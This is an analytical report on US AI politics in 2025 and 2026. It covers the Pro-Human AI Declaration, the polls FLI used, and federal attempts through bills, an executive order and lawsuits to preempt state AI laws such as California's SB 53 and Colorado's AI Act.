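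Ekō, a progressive campaign group that ran the same petition as the Statement on Superintelligence, was the only organised progressive group to join FLI's coalition before the Declaration. FLI's total of 71,390 signatures, which it must have reached between late October and late November 2025, included 5,000 from Ekō. The other signatories FLI publicised were individuals. Rice, a prominent Democrat, signed the statement, but no union or advocacy group joined the coalition with her.

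Coalition members wrote the Declaration at several in-person workshops and then ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated 26–28 January, and FLI released it on 4 March. Max Tegmark helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn. People who want to join the mailing list on the Declaration's website are directed to "Protect What's Human", an FLI advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million in five states. Other groups took part in the drafting, but FLI clearly did much of the organising.

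The document contains 33 principles, including labels for AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause certain serious harms. One principle repeats the demand of the Statement on Superintelligence almost word for word, including both of its conditions.

Organisations that endorsed it included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America. Conservative endorsers included the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Justin Bullock of ARI endorsed it as an individual, but ARI is not on the list of organisations.

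About two dozen of the groups that signed the Demand Progress letter, roughly one in ten, also endorsed the Declaration, either directly or through a close affiliate. These endorsers include Demand Progress's education fund, the teachers' and actors' unions, Common Cause and Encode. Signers of the letter that did not endorse the Declaration include the Service Employees International Union, the AI Now Institute, Common Sense Media and Mozilla. Some may never have been asked, and others may have disliked the demand on superintelligence or appearing alongside Bannon.

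The groups that did join the Declaration had defended state laws in November without mentioning superintelligence, and four months later they formally backed a prohibition on it. But the prohibition was one principle among 33, and a teachers' union could easily have signed for the seven principles on children, families and human relationships. At least one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, publicly expressed reservations, supporting the Declaration's "animating vision" but noting that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

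No principle in the Declaration mentions preemption or the states. The closest one, headed "No Corporate Welfare", opposes exempting AI companies from regulatory oversight. Kleinman had used the same phrase against preemption in November, which suggests that the preemption fight influenced the text. Even so, people who had signed the statement could endorse the Declaration without taking any position on who should regulate AI.

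The number of endorsers means little because the list of organisations contains duplicates, one-person businesses and an entry that reads only "Humanity". The endorsements from Bannon, the teachers' union and the Institute for Family Studies are informative because each has a following and something to lose by appearing beside the others.

### What the polls measured

FLI published the statement with a national poll of American adults. Hardin reports that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

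The 64 percent figure combines two answers. Transformer, which discloses that FLI funds its publisher, reports that 30 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34 percent would accept it once it was confirmed that it can be made safe and controlled. Nearly half of the 64 percent therefore wanted something stricter than the statement. According to a caption in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025), the public "generally agreed with the statement". That is fair for the statement's safety condition, but neither answer covers its second condition, public consent.

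Tegmark claimed in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who liked the status quo from 100. The other 95 percent would include people who had no opinion and people who wanted some regulation but might not object to a race.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank that later endorsed the Declaration, conducted the poll on preemption with the polling firm YouGov. The poll's release coincided with the NBC News article, which the institute's *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, backlash erupts over push to block* (2025) dates to 21 November. The adults surveyed opposed congressional preemption by about 3 to 1. FLI's November newsletter repeated the ratio without naming a source.

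NBC News gives neither the percentages nor the wording of the question. A 3-to-1 ratio could mean 75 percent against 25, or 45 percent against 15 with 40 percent undecided. Few people have thought about preemption before a pollster asks, so a question about "blocking states from protecting residents" would probably get a different answer from one about "a single national standard".

Both sponsors wanted the results they got, but the results still have some value. The Demand Progress letter cites a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, which is at least consistent with them. Most Americans probably do favour more regulation of AI than they have, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

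A second poll, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of opposing statements. It found that 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. That is five points higher than in October, but the difference doesn't show that support rose by that much, because the polls used different methods. Likely voters differ from adults in general, and a choice between two statements pushes undecided people to pick a side. A sample of that size also has a margin of error of about three points.

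None of the published results shows how many people hold both views, but they imply a minimum. If 64 percent of adults want superintelligence to wait and 75 percent oppose preemption, at least 39 percent must hold both views. If only 45 percent oppose preemption, the minimum falls to 9 percent. Even a large overlap would not show that people connect the two issues, because someone who simply distrusts technology companies would side with FLI on both.

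## Attempts to block state laws after the statement

House Republican leaders resumed their effort to preempt state AI laws less than four weeks after FLI released its statement. Over the following year, they and the White House tried to block state laws through the annual defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and agency guidance. One Republican and one Democrat also drafted a bill that combined preemption with safety duties. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws.

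### The defence bill

On Monday 17 November 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that House leaders were promoting NDAA language that would ban states from enforcing their AI laws. Trump endorsed the idea the next evening. In a post that Quinlan reproduced, he demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", complained about "Woke AI" and warned that China would otherwise catch up. David Sacks also backed preemption. Scalise had not published any text, so it was unclear whether the "standard" would contain any rules for companies.

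Republicans split again within days, as they had in the summer. Governor Ron DeSantis wrote that "sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters", and Sarah Huckabee Sanders told leaders to drop the plan and "protect our kids and communities". *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) also lists Josh Hawley as an opponent and Ted Cruz and Jay Obernolte as supporters. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the measure a "poison pill". A civil rights advocate whom Quinlan interviewed said that neither John Thune nor Speaker Mike Johnson had done much to promote it.

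In early December Scalise announced that the NDAA would not include preemption. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, credits a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. He works for ARI, which belonged to that coalition, and the number of Senate votes required is a simpler explanation. The moratorium had been part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority, so its opponents had to win over four Republicans. The defence bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus, and all 47 of its members had voted against the moratorium in July.

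Democrats could therefore have blocked the NDAA provision without help from the populist right. They might have hesitated to hold up a defence bill, though, and objections from Republican governors and Bannon made it harder for Scalise to blame the delay on Democrats. The coalition held together, but because there was no vote, the episode is weaker evidence of Bannon's influence than the July fight.

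Opponents of preemption hardly mentioned superintelligence. DeSantis objected to the procedure, and Sanders talked about children. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said Americans wanted "safeguards that protect kids, workers, and families". The whistleblowers' letter was an exception, since it referred to loss of control. Supporters of preemption didn't discuss superintelligence much either. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, published an estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expected from faster adoption of AI. The total therefore depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions about growth.

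### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, issuing Executive Order 14365 to tell federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. The order could not preempt state law by itself, because an executive order directs federal officials and can override a state only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

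| Who must act | Instruction | Why state laws survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | A court has to agree |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 | The list has no legal force |
| Commerce Department | Deny states with such laws some BEAD money | A state can give up the money and keep its law |
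| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | The agency needs authority from a statute |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | A policy statement does not bind courts |
| White House advisers | Draft a preemption bill | Congress has to pass it |

The BEAD condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for building its networks. Cruz tried to use the same programme as leverage in June 2025, but the Senate removed his provision. Trump was now attaching a similar condition on his own authority, so a state that loses money could argue in court that Congress sets the terms of federal grants.

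A draft that leaked on 19 November already included the task force and the funding threat. It criticised SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophic risk, but the signed order singled out only Colorado's AI Act, a law on discrimination by automated systems. Trump also added an instruction for the advisers drafting the preemption bill to leave alone state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and how states buy and use AI themselves.

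The child-safety exception looks like a response to Blackburn, Sanders and the parents' groups, whose complaints had mattered most in both congressional fights. No exception covers catastrophic risk. SB 53 no longer appeared in the text, but it was no safer, because the Commerce Department could still put it on the list and the proposed disclosure standard was aimed at the kind of reporting that SB 53 requires.

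Privacy advocates attacked the order at once. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called it "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The promised legislative proposal, for a "minimally burdensome national standard", followed on 20 March 2026. EPIC considered it "light on protection", and FLI's Michael Kleinman objected to preemption without meaningful guardrails, while CCIA's president welcomed the proposal. The sides were those one would expect from 2025, but the coalition that had twice stopped Congress could not stop the president from signing the order, because there was no amendment to lobby for and no vote to win.

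### Colorado, Minnesota and the courts

The government's first major case began on 9 April 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over the state's AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The law would have required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting systems designed to increase diversity.

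xAI had also argued that the law burdened interstate commerce and compelled speech. The government left both arguments out. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, point out that its complaint did not discuss effects on other states and that its press statement did not mention the task force. That is surprising, given that supporters of preemption had spent a year complaining about states regulating the national market. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Sacks's defence of the suit, which was that AI models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

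An equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. xAI's compelled-speech claim is a greater threat to SB 53, because the law consists mostly of disclosure duties. But in a separate case, a federal judge had already refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. xAI's appeal was pending in late April.

Before any judge considered the arguments, Colorado agreed to delay enforcement. On 27 April, Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, granted a joint request to bar the state's attorney general from starting enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for an injunction. xAI had until 28 days after Colorado adopted its detailed rules to file that motion. The bar also applied to any replacement law passed in that session. Cooper and colleagues describe it as protecting xAI, but the order does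 not limit it to xAI, so other companies seem to have benefited too. The order is not evidence of who would have won, because the parties had asked for the delay.

On 14 May, 20 days after the Justice Department got involved, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This was the administration's clearest success of the year. However, Polis and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had long had doubts about the original law, and legislators had already postponed it. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado's leaders already wanted.

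The FTC was slower. On 1 July it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory appears to be that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a state law must give way if it makes a company deceive its customers by altering a model's truthful answers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The theory also depends on a contestable reading of what such laws require, since a duty to check a hiring tool for bias need not involve changing a true answer. More basically, Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC was using as its example, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

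In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views. Trump's exception for child safety did not rule this out, because it applied only to the proposed legislation, and the ban protects adults as well. But Blackburn's supporters would probably be especially unwilling to lose this law.

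Neither case concerned the safety of frontier models. The Commerce Department, meanwhile, had missed its March deadline and still had not published its list of onerous laws by 29 April. States went on legislating: Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA had asked him on 7 May to veto it. As of 29 November, the task force had not produced a court ruling against a state AI law. (The Justice Department set up another AI task force that month, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

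### The May letter and access to new models

In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 Trump allies signed a letter asking for powerful AI models to be vetted before release. The populist right was asking for something close to FLI's demand, in the form of a policy a government could adopt. The letter went well beyond the complaint about an "amnesty" for Big Tech that Bannon had broadcast in the summer of 2025.

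The request was still weaker than the statement, because it would let a company build a superintelligence and use it internally without releasing it. Support for vetting also doesn't imply support for state laws, since a single federal body could do the vetting. The letter is therefore better evidence that Bannon was sincerely worried about advanced AI than that this worry led him to defend the states.

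The White House responded to similar concerns in June with an executive order on access to new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On paper, this is much weaker than vetting because companies could decline to take part.

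By September the administration had adopted the word "superintelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". On the same day Vice President Vance promoted an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The president was now celebrating AI under almost the same name that his supporter Bannon used for something he wanted to hold back.

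### From the Great American AI Act to a federal floor

Obernolte had said in February 2025 that Congress could not "preempt something with nothing". On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not have passed or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* adds that the bill would have written existing federal AI programmes into law.

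The draft was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and it divided the interests of the people who had defeated the moratorium. State laws on deepfakes, chatbots for children and automated hiring mostly regulate how people use AI, so many of them would probably have survived. The laws most exposed were SB 53 and New York's frontier law. A parents' group could therefore have accepted the draft and lost little, while an AI safety group had to decide whether the federal duties were worth more than the state laws it would lose. One safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

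After the July 2025 vote, Transformer bet that a moratorium limited to extreme risks would have passed. The June draft was close to such a moratorium and also offered federal rules, which made it more attractive, but it never reached a vote. This doesn't show whether Transformer was right, because Congress had little time. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut" by mid-September.

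On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. The treatment of state laws changed with each version.

| Version | State rules it would block | Stricter state rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Blocked |
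| FRONTIER Act, July | "New substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Blocked in those three areas, if new |
| Trahan's summary, 19 November | Laws weaker than the federal one | Allowed |

The word "new" in the July text might have left SB 53 in force while preventing California from strengthening it. The bill also preserved generally applicable law, protections for minors, rules for companies and people who use AI, and the states' control over their own purchasing. These exceptions addressed most of the objections from 2025. The remaining dispute was over who should regulate frontier developers, which had barely come up in the fight over the moratorium.

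Trahan's November summary settled that question in the states' favour by turning the bill into a federal floor. FLI, ARI and other groups had asked Senate leaders for this in September. But Trahan released her summary 16 days after her party won an election, and that result probably influenced the change more than the lobbying did. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, came from Trahan alone, so Obernolte may not have agreed to the change. Trahan had not yet published the new text.

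A floor would also be hard to apply when state and federal laws differ in more than one way. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is plainly stricter than California's 15 days. But if a federal law required confidential reports within a day and a state required public ones within a week, someone would have to decide which law protected people more. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which CCIA and its allies had wanted preemption to end.

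### Where preemption stood after the midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Any preemption bill in the new Congress will therefore need Democratic support from the start, and a bill that only bans state laws has almost no chance of getting it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

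Some state officials want such a standard too. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Asking for federal rules doesn't mean agreeing to give up state ones, and a federal floor would let them have both.

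However, Trump can veto any bill, and he asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard that replaces the states' rules. Democrats will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. If neither side compromises, the state laws will stay in force, along with an executive order that has so far had little effect on them. Defenders of state law can accept that outcome, but it does nothing for signatories who wanted superintelligence prohibited.
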